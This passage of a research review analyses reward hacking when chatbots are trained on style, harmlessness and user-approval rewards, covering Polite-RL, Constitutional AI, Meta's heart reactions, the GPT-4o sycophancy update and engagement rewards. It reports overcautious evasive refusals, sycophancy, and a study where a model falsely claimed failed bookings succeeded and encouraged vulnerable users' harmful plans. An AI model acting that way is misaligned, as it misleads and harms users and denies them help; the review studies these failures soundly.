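Polite-RL's gain in politeness was statistically significant but its gain in quality was not, so we can safely conclude only that quality did not fall by much. The test could detect a substantial fall, because another system, which retrieved polite replies by word overlap, scored 3.15 for quality, 0.27 below the original model, and that difference was significant.

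Quality may have held up because Polite-RL raised the classifier's score by only 0.12 (last column). The stock sentences scored 0.93, compared with 0.72 for the labelled model's replies, but raters found the stock sentences hardly any politer and less relevant. If Polite-RL had pushed its score higher, it could have earned much more reward by producing such sentences.

A few of its replies already show this tendency. When one character describes a man's lips twisting into a smile, the model answers "your lips are so beautiful", which compliments the wrong person. Niu and Bansal also point out that some questions, such as asking for someone's name, leave little room for courtesy. A model forced to be polite anyway might answer with something like "My humble name is".

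In a footnote, Niu and Bansal describe a variant that worked less well. It replaced the constant baseline of 0.5 with a self-critical baseline, the politeness score of the reply the model produces by choosing the most likely word at every step. A sampled reply then earns a positive reward only if it is more polite than that reply. They suspect that this pushes the model to be as polite as possible, which usually results in "a few very generic and very polite responses".

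That explanation is incomplete, because changing the baseline does not change the average gradient. But a self-critical baseline rises with the model's score, which usually makes the gradient less noisy, and a less noisy gradient can move the policy further in the same number of steps. If that happened here, the switch effectively increased the optimisation pressure, and Niu and Bansal's own model was apparently close to collapsing into stock replies.

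### The same method on gendered style and emotion

Su and colleagues ran Polite-RL on Chinese posts and replies as a comparison for their own method. Annotators marked a reply as female if a man was very unlikely to have written it, and as male if a woman was very unlikely to have. The reward came from BERT, an early pretrained language model, which was trained on about 31,000 of these labels and classified replies with about 91.7% accuracy. For emotion, the researchers used an existing dataset and trained for liking, disgust, happiness, anger and sadness. Five annotators rated the replies from 1 to 5, and a 3 for style meant that the reply had no obvious style.

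Polite-RL raised gendered style from 3.01 to 4.11 and lowered quality from 3.19 to 2.32. Emotional style rose from 2.82 to 4.47, and quality fell from 3.09 to 2.35.

In the sample replies, the first few words respond to the user and the rest raises the reward. To a user who gets up at about five every day, the female version replied, "I have already got up, I like him, I like him." The male version replied, "Just keep sleeping, I am a straight man and I like you." Su and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of possible replies. Random sampling seldom finds a sentence that is both stylish and apt, but it often finds a common phrase that the classifier scores highly, and training then reinforces that phrase. The covariance result applies here to a few frequent phrases.

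The replies also became less varied, as would be expected if the same tags turn up everywhere. On the gender data, distinct words fell from 19.7% to 13.2% of all words generated, and distinct pairs of neighbouring words fell from 67.8% to 55.0%. Both measures fell by similar amounts on the emotion data.

Training for female style reduced quality more per point of style gained than training for male style. Male style rose by 1.59 points while quality fell by 0.82, whereas female style rose by only 0.60 while quality fell by 0.91. One possible reason is that the classifier rewarded both "I am a straight man" and "I like him", although the first leaves a human reader in no doubt about the speaker's gender and the second is much weaker evidence. If so, the female result is the clearer case of reward hacking.

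The annotators also ranked the systems on style and content together. Polite-RL beat the original model on both datasets, with average ranks of 2.47 against 2.86 for gender and 2.56 against 3.43 for emotion (lower is better). Annotators who had been told to value style were generally willing to accept lower quality for it, except with female style, where the original model ranked slightly ahead.

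### Letting only the style words change

Su and colleagues' remedy, information-guided reinforcement learning, restricts where the model may experiment. It starts by measuring how strongly each word $x$ goes with each style $s$, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x;s)=\log\frac{p(x,s)}{p(x)\,p(s)}=\log\frac{p(s\mid x)}{p(s)}.$$

PMI is zero if the word is as common in that style as elsewhere and positive if it is more common. A word counts as stylistic if its PMI is at least three quarters of the highest PMI of any word with that style. The highest possible PMI is $\log(1/p(s))$, for a word that appears only in that style. If such a word exists, the rule reduces to $p(s\mid x)\ge p(s)^{1/4}$. About 4.5% of replies in the gender data are female and 1.5% male, so a word then counts as female if at least 46% of its uses are in female replies, and as male if at least 35% are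 in male ones.

During training, the model then works through a human reply word by word. It must copy every neutral word but can choose any word in place of a stylistic one. For example, if the human reply is "My husband and his friends" and the target style is male, "husband" and "his" are stylistic, and a good completion is "My wife and her friends". The classifier scores the completed reply, and the usual reward loss reinforces or discourages it. The objective also includes an imitation loss and a smoothing term that draws the model towards common word pairs. Once training ends, none of this is needed, and the model writes its replies freely.

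To test how much the choice of positions mattered, the researchers also trained a version that freed each position at random, with probability 0.2, instead of using PMI.

| System | Gendered style | Quality | Emotional style | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.01 | 3.19 | 2.82 | 3.09 |
| Polite-RL | 4.11 | 2.32 | 4.47 | 2.35 |
| Guided by PMI | 3.84 | 3.01 | 3.99 | 2.89 |
| Random positions | 3.43 | 2.94 | 3.22 | 2.93 |

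The guided model kept about three quarters of Polite-RL's gain in style and avoided about three quarters of its loss in quality. Its replies were more varied than the original model's, and it had the best average rank on both datasets. The random version preserved quality about as well, so this benefit seems to come from copying most of a human reply, and PMI mainly helps the model to find the style.

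For happiness, the guided model outscored Polite-RL on style (4.79 against 4.73) and the original model on quality (3.27 against 3.08), so a strong style did not require worse replies, at least for that emotion. For anger, the guided model lost 0.40 points of quality, compared with 1.18 for Polite-RL.

The method needs a human reply to every training message to copy from. It also treats style as a matter of individual words, which works better for "husband" and "wife" than for politeness. Niu and Bansal observe that politeness depends on grammar and word order. For example, "please" can be courteous or curt depending on its position in the sentence. The reward still measures only style, so if the model had written "My wife and his friends" and the classifier had scored it highly, training would have reinforced the mismatch. Even the successful replies show traces of the earlier reward hacking,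 as when the guided female chatbot told the early riser, "I am a woman who never gets up late."

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ most clearly in how much they changed the target attribute. Raters put Niu and Bansal's gain in politeness at 0.39 points, and Su and colleagues' gains at 1.10 for gender and 1.65 for emotion. The rating scales differ, but gaps this large suggest that Su and colleagues' models were under much more optimization pressure. If so, the results need not conflict, because Niu and Bansal may have stopped before quality began to fall, and Su and colleagues well after. Niu and Bansal's experience with the self-critical baseline also supports this explanation. However, neither team rated quality at several levels of pressure, so nobody has measured how quality changes as pressure increases with this method.

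The imitation loss may be responsible for the difference in movement. Its effect can be worked out for a single context. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a person gives reply $y$ and $a(y)$ the reply's score, between 0 and 1. The policy that minimises

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)-w\sum_y\pi(y)\,a(y)$$

gives every reply that people use the probability

$$\pi(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\mu-w\,a(y)},$$

where the constant $\mu$ keeps the total at 1. If $\mu$ were above $1+w$, every denominator would be above 1 and the probabilities would add up to less than 1. So $\mu\le 1+w$, and

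$$\pi(y)\ \ge\ \frac{p(y)}{1+w}.$$

With Niu and Bansal's weight of 2, a human reply can lose at most two thirds of its probability, however badly it scores. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, a low-scoring reply can become up to 22,000 times rarer than in the reference model.

This bound also allows a rough check on the other study. If two thirds of the replies rose to a perfect style rating of 5 and the rest stayed the same, male style could rise from 2.99 to at most 4.33 and emotional style from 2.82 to 4.27. Su and colleagues measured 4.58 and 4.47. The calculation assumes ideal training and an imitation loss that covers replies of every style, and it ignores that their chatbots chose each word from only the 20 most likely. Still, the ratings suggest that their version of Polite-RL gave the imitation loss less weight, or left it out. They describe only the reward term, and they give loss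 weights for their own method but not for Polite-RL.

Work on summarisation shows what removing the anchor can do. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), the source of Niu and Bansal's combined loss, trained models to summarise news articles. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human summary. Raters then scored 100 summaries from each model from 1 to 10.

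| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Summaries from models trained only on the reward often ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Adding the imitation loss fixed this but also removed more than half of the gain in ROUGE-L. An anchor like the imitation loss therefore works at least partly by limiting the rise in score, so the explanation based on optimization pressure overlaps with the one based on the anchor.

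The studies also used different classifiers and attributes. Su and colleagues' classifier had the higher reported accuracy, but the model still exploited it. Their annotators had looked for replies that one sex would almost never write. A single phrase can be enough to meet that criterion, so a classifier trained on those labels could easily learn to reward single phrases. Politeness usually depends on more of the sentence. The gender data also contained few examples of gendered style for the model to learn from, since 94% of replies were neutral. These explanations are plausible, but the studies differed in classifier, attribute, language and raters all at once, so their results don't show which difference mattered.

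Training a dialogue model on a style that is rare in its data may lower quality even without a reward. Su and colleagues tested two systems that receive the desired style as an input and learn by imitation: Speaker, which represents the style as a vector of numbers, and ECM, which has a memory module for stylistic expressions. On the gender data, Speaker scored 1.43 for quality and ECM scored 2.10, both lower than Polite-RL. On the emotion data, both scored about the same as Polite-RL. *Neural Stylistic Response Generation with Disentangled Latent Variables* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) likewise notes that chatbots' responses often become less relevant when developers strengthen their style with text that doesn't come from conversations. Some of the quality loss that Su and colleagues measured may therefore have little to do with reinforcement learning.

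Reimplementation is another possible cause of Polite-RL's quality loss. Niu and Bansal released TensorFlow code for *polite dialogue generation*, while Su and colleagues built their own system in PyTorch. *Prototype-to-Style* (2020) shows how much scores can vary with different code and raters. It trained Speaker and ECM on the same gender dataset and had five annotators rate them on the same scale. Speaker scored 2.68 for quality, compared with 1.43 in Su and colleagues' study, and ECM scored 2.67, compared with 2.10. The difference for Speaker is larger than the loss that Su and colleagues attribute to Polite-RL on gender.

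On the emotion data, though, the two sets of ratings nearly agree, at 2.16 and 2.34 for Speaker and 2.22 both times for ECM. Polite-RL's loss of 0.74 on emotion is much larger than these differences, so it is the more trustworthy of Su and colleagues' two results. The easiest way to settle the disagreement would be to run Niu and Bansal's code on their own data, steadily increasing the reward weight, and have people rate the replies at each weight.

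### Harmlessness and stock reassurance

Stock phrases also appeared in far larger models that Anthropic trained to be harmless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, they recommended therapy or professional help. The reward came from a preference model trained on comparisons between replies, which covered both helpfulness and harmlessness.

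The researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. To be harmless, a model only has to recognise a dangerous request and say something like "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than giving good help. The data added to the problem because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply in each pair, so the model could learn what to avoid but little about how to answer a difficult question well. Training on a larger share of requests for help partly solved the problem.

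The KL penalty was too weak to have helped much at the settings the paper reports. The coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. A 0.1-point gap between two replies corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that people will choose the higher-scoring one.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgments of harmlessness with those of a language model, which compared replies according to 16 written principles. They kept human judgments of helpfulness. Over-trained models became too harsh, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy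 exactly as you are", and offered to listen. The reply answers the question, but the reassurance is a stock phrase added to the end, much like "I like him".

Bai and colleagues tried several fixes. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, drew a principle at random for each comparison, and made the labels less extreme. Less extreme labels mattered most when the judging model reasoned step by step, because its probabilities then tended to be close to 0% or 100%. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

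A possible reason is that less extreme labels lead to smaller score gaps, which leave the policy less to gain from making a harmless reply sound even more harmless. The preference model sets the probability that reply A beats reply B at $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their scores. Matching a label of 99% requires a score difference of 4.6 points, while a label of 60% requires only 0.4. Bai and colleagues judged these fixes by reading samples and do not say how common the boilerplate was before or after.

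*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained one preference model only on 97,706 comparisons in which a language model judged which reply was better for humanity. They trained a second on the same comparisons plus an equal number of human judgments of helpfulness. They then used each preference model to train a copy of the same 175-billion-parameter model, on the same prompts, for 500 steps.

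Without the helpfulness data, the model performed best after about 250 steps, and then its answers became evasive. Before this training, when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, it chose immortality because that would leave time to acquire power. By step 250, it replied that it could not answer questions about preferences. By step 500, it also suggested talking to family, friends or mental health professionals, and offered details of counselling services.

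Whether the model was still becoming more harmless depended on the measure. An automatic scorer trained on human ratings of harm gave it the lowest harm score of the models compared. Crowdworkers rated it lower late in training because they had been told to penalise evasion when both replies were harmless.

The model trained with helpfulness data did not become evasive, and crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as a model trained directly to avoid harmful replies. Most of the evasion was therefore unnecessary for harmlessness, which suggests that a real conflict between the two goals was not its main cause. A likely explanation is that adding a second reward, as later methods do more systematically, kept empty replies from scoring well. But Kundu and colleagues also rounded the language model's judgments to yes or no for the second preference model, so the helpfulness data were not the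 only difference.

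## Optimising for users' approval in deployed assistants

In the harmlessness experiments, crowdworkers and language models supplied the preferences. A company with a public chatbot can collect feedback more cheaply from its users, who press thumbs-up buttons, attach emojis to replies, and come back the next day or stay away. Developers can train a model for approval in the same way as for politeness, although approval is less clearly a property of the reply because it also depends on what the user hoped to hear.

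### Training on heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer to predict these hearts, then used its predictions to reward a model. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers over-sampled these replies to make up 10% of their million training examples. The scorer, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, read the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. On later conversations, it ranked a reply with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. It was poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and the researchers expected it to be useful mainly for tone.

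Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both learned from expert annotators' choices. They differed only in the weight on hearts: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training repeatedly sampled four replies to a prompt and moved the model towards the highest-scoring one, under a KL penalty. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the heart and helpfulness rewards were never applied to the same reply in training. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the models and recorded at least a million prompts for each.

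| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users, against weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

From a base of 0.1%, a 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Reply length explains little of the increase, since the researchers had checked before training that the scorer's correlation with length was small (0.10), and replies became only 1% longer at the middle weight and 2% shorter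 at the highest.

The models also learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, the model replied "Bye! Take care" turn after turn to a user who typed gibberish. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues traced the goodbyes to the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation that went well. This is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because a model can say goodbye without the conversation having gone well.

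Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, but the middle-weight model seems to differ from the highest-weight one only in degree. At the middle weight, the share of replies with "bye" had already nearly tripled and follow-up questions had halved. In one sample comparing the middle model with the baseline, a user says hello and the reply with the higher heart score begins, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you."

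At the highest weight, hearts rose by 28%, but the farewells account for little of that gain. They appeared in about an additional 2% of replies, and if a farewell doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2%. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone.

The scorer continued to track real hearts under training. Its mean score rose by 18% and 33%, and both figures lie within the confidence intervals for the rise in real hearts. Users gave more hearts, but a heart is an unreliable sign of a good reply. This problem differs from the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, in which the proxy stops tracking the quantity it was trained to predict.

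Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with user retention. When the share of replies to which a new user gave a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This link may not be causal, since people who like an assistant will probably both reward it and return to it. Even if it were causal, training raised the share of replies that received hearts by at most 0.028 percentage points, which would improve the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

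### Why helpfulness fell

The model with the 28% gain lost the most helpfulness, although the paper's introduction describes that gain as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Han and colleagues report falls in helpfulness of 4% at the middle weight and 16% at the highest, but percentages of a reward model's score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. Differences in score are easier to interpret. If the scores follow the usual preference model, the gap of 0.25 at the highest weight is noticeable, since annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The gap of 0.07 at the middle weight is small and corresponds to 52%.

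Their explanation is a fixed "optimization budget", in which effort spent on hearts is no longer available for helpfulness. They also report that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated. These two claims seem at first to conflict, because the earlier derivation for a weighted sum of rewards implies that putting more weight on one of two scores with positive covariance raises the other.

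That derivation holds $\beta$ constant and lets the policy drift as far as the extra reward takes it. The budget explanation makes more sense if the distance from the reference model, $d$, is held constant instead. For short distances, the earlier approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h]-\mathbb{E}_0[h]\approx\sqrt2\,\sigma_h\,d\,\mathrm{corr}(h,R),\qquad R=w_h h+w_a a,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness, $a$ is the heart score and $R$ is the combined reward. The correlation is 1 if the reward is helpfulness alone and falls when anything else joins it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, equal variances and a correlation of 0.3 between the two scores, it is 0.94. A model trained on both rewards would therefore get 94% of the possible gain in helpfulness, even though the two scores rise together.

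A budget of this kind can reduce the gain in helpfulness but cannot turn it into a loss while the correlation stays positive. The models trained on hearts should therefore still be more helpful than the starting model. Han and colleagues give scores only for the three trained models, so their results do not test this prediction. They also do not report how far each model moved.

The other possibility is that the covariance changed sign during training, as it did in the four-reply example. On the prompts reserved for the heart reward, only the KL penalty protected helpfulness. Once most replies were friendly, the ones with the highest heart scores may have been those that ended the conversation when a question would have served the user better. The farewells and the missing follow-up questions fit this account, but the farewells are too rare to explain the whole loss. If the extra farewells,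 which made up 2% of replies, had lowered the mean by 0.25 on their own, each would have had to score about 12 points worse. The loss must be spread over many other replies, as it would be if the budget explanation were right.

The reported correlation may also pool all prompts, which would make it a poor guide to the covariance among replies to the same prompt. Han and colleagues could measure that covariance with little extra compute by running both scorers, at several points in training, on the four replies their method already draws for each prompt. They could also train for longer at the same weights. Helpfulness should then recover if the training budget was the constraint, or fall further if the covariance had turned negative.

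Optimising for hearts conflicts more plainly with safety. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so training on even a perfect predictor of hearts would discourage refusals. Filtering such cases out of the data had little effect, so the researchers relied on the safety reward instead. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points at both weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

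On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

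OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from that week, attributed the failure to too much focus on "short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings had probably amplified the shift.

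When a model is trained on a weighted sum of rewards, two changes that would each still discourage flattery can together encourage it. Suppose that flattery raises the thumbs reward by 0.5 points and lowers the primary reward by 0.3. Adding the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.5 leaves flattery with a net loss of 0.05. Lowering the primary reward's weight from 1 to 0.8, with no thumbs reward, leaves a net loss of 0.24. With both changes, flattery has a net gain of 0.01, so enough training will favour it, and testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

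OpenAI did not publish its weights or any run without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can say how much that reward contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and give a similar but blunter account. They report that the teams that examined the update found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

The update did well in offline evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, people preferred the new model's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The new reward had trained the model to win much the same approval that these tests measured, so they were little independent evidence that it was better. The most independent check came from experienced staff who talked to the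 model, and some of them said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the test users had liked it.

Complaints began at once. Users give a thumbs-up to a single reply, but a compliment that pleases them once may annoy them when it comes with every answer. This could explain why the A/B tests and the public reaction differed so much. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and then spent about a day restoring the previous version of the model. That version, from late March, also had the problem to some extent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, but the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

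OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, give hands-on testing more weight and offer some users an early trial version. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no technical details. The company also said it cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, though it still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. In October, an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

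Some users liked the agreeable manner. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less, and some complained that it was cold. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, users attached to the model protested again. Fortune (2026) put the number who still used it every day at about 100,000, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users. An average approval rate does not show such differences between users.

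### Do ratings favour agreement?

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people reward a model for agreeing with them. Research since then suggests that they do so much more in some situations than in others. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much replies agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices between replies. They counted how often people preferred the reply that agreed more, then subtracted how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

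| Collection | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (votes from real users) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in every collection, and many of the positive gaps came from claims that deserved agreement. The exception is the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims, where a preference for agreement does the most harm. Chatbot Arena votes are also the most similar to thumbs-up ratings, because people are judging replies to their own messages.

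Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjectured that ratings from the person who wrote the message would favour agreement more than ratings from a stranger. A rater who shares a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it, and the person who wrote a mistaken message usually does share it. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, but the three collections also differ in topics, models and instructions. A proper test would have message writers and strangers rate the same replies.

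Shapira and colleagues also show when training turns such a preference into more sycophancy. Let $p$ be the probability that the original model agrees with a false claim. Under the optimal policy, that probability changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing and correcting replies, $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. If the model almost never agrees with the claim, mild training has little to amplify. Because the exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make sycophancy grow under strong pressure even when corrections score better on average.

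To measure how often reward models prefer agreement, researchers used factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or an unfounded challenge. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Public reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Optimising against the same reward model can therefore make an assistant less honest with some users and more honest with others.

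For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers classified more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs up or down, looking for those in which the assistant might distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but those in which users had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it had a lower share. Ratings seem to reflect the harms that users notice. Because each rating covered a whole conversation, the researchers could not tell whether users would have preferred a different reply at any particular point.

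The same researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic uses to train for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting replies with this model barely changed the rate of such distorting replies in 360 invented conversations designed to tempt the assistant into them. This broader training signal therefore did not favour them, as users apparently did, but it did little to discourage them either.

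Reinforcement learning may not be the main source of sycophancy in general. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (*Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the supervised fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. These models learned from fixed pairs of replies rather than from a reward for live users' approval, so the result does not contradict OpenAI's account of its update, but it suggests that removing a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would leave much of a model's sycophancy in place.

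Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI said it had sometimes seen memory make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a paragraph describing the user before the user's message and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should not have. Without further training, the rate rose by 7 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 to 21.4 points in individual models.

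### When the judge's instructions reward agreement

Developers can also train a model to agree with users without any user ratings, by describing an attribute carelessly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers then used GRPO to train one copy of Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps on those instructions and another on instructions that favoured the opposite.

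Averaged over the 20 values, models trained towards a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained against it and 37.9% for models trained with a neutral judge. The gap between the first two groups was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 at the end, so it was still growing when training stopped. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 points.

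The researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce this effect, and 20 values picked at random gave gaps in both directions, so the experiment does not show how often the problem arises in practice. The instructions defined support as agreement, so the experiment also does not show that being supportive requires agreeing with falsehoods. This makes the effect closer to reward hacking than to a real conflict, and better instructions might remove much of it.

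### Rewards for engagement

Some developers reward signs of increased product use instead of ratings. Chai Research, which runs a chatbot companion app, published an early large-scale test of this approach in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained one scorer to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, another to predict whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third to predict both. The chatbot generated four replies to each message and sent the highest-scoring one, so its parameters did not change. The researchers compared each version with the same chatbot without a scorer.

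| Scorer predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Conversation length and retention are both common measures of engagement, but the scorer that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back a month later. The choice of signal also affects a model's habits. Meta's models learned to end conversations when trained on heart reactions, whereas OpenAI's staff found that the April update prolonged them too readily. Irvine and colleagues did not measure relevance or accuracy, so their gains do not show whether the replies improved in other ways.

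Simulations suggest that optimising for approval can seriously reduce accuracy. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. In sales, a 6.3% gain came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. These increases are relative, so disinformation could nearly triple and still be uncommon if it was rare at first. The models were also writing posts and advertisements for an audience rather than answering one person's question.

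In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, repeating the training on fresh conversations from each new version of the model. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Admitting the error tended to earn a bad rating, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wanted support for harmful plans such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

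The model learned to give harmful advice even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to it. It gave the advice to those users and behaved properly with everyone else. This follows from the formula for the best policy, which applies to each context separately. A reply that would lose approval from 98% of users can still score best with the rest if the conversation reveals which kind of user is speaking. The simulated conversations did reveal this because the researchers had written signs of gullibility or dependence into the vulnerable users' descriptions, but real users may be harder to tell apart.

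Manipulative behaviour would barely affect an average over all users, and the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training on existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to the training improved their scores but did not reduce the harmful behaviour by much. Using a language-model judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but in some runs the model learned subtler manipulation that the judge did not detect.

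## Warmth, empathy and factual accuracy

When Meta trained its models on heart reactions, they became both warmer and less helpful, but the experiment could not show whether warmth was the cause. Two research groups have studied that question directly, and they disagree. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, conclude that warmth reduces accuracy. Shi and colleagues reply that the fine-tuning data caused most of the loss in accuracy.

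Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from SFT, and only one run used reinforcement learning. The SFT results still matter for attribute rewards because they bear on whether warmth and accuracy really conflict.

### Fine-tuning on warm replies

Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT, balancing them across factual, creative, technical, advice-seeking, refused and other requests. They told GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts, then compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. Their warmth metric, SocioT Warmth, agreed poorly with human judgments in Shi and colleagues' test of empathy scorers,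 but human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

The models then answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and MedQA (medical exams), plus 125 prompts that invited disinformation. GPT-4o marked their free-text answers. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

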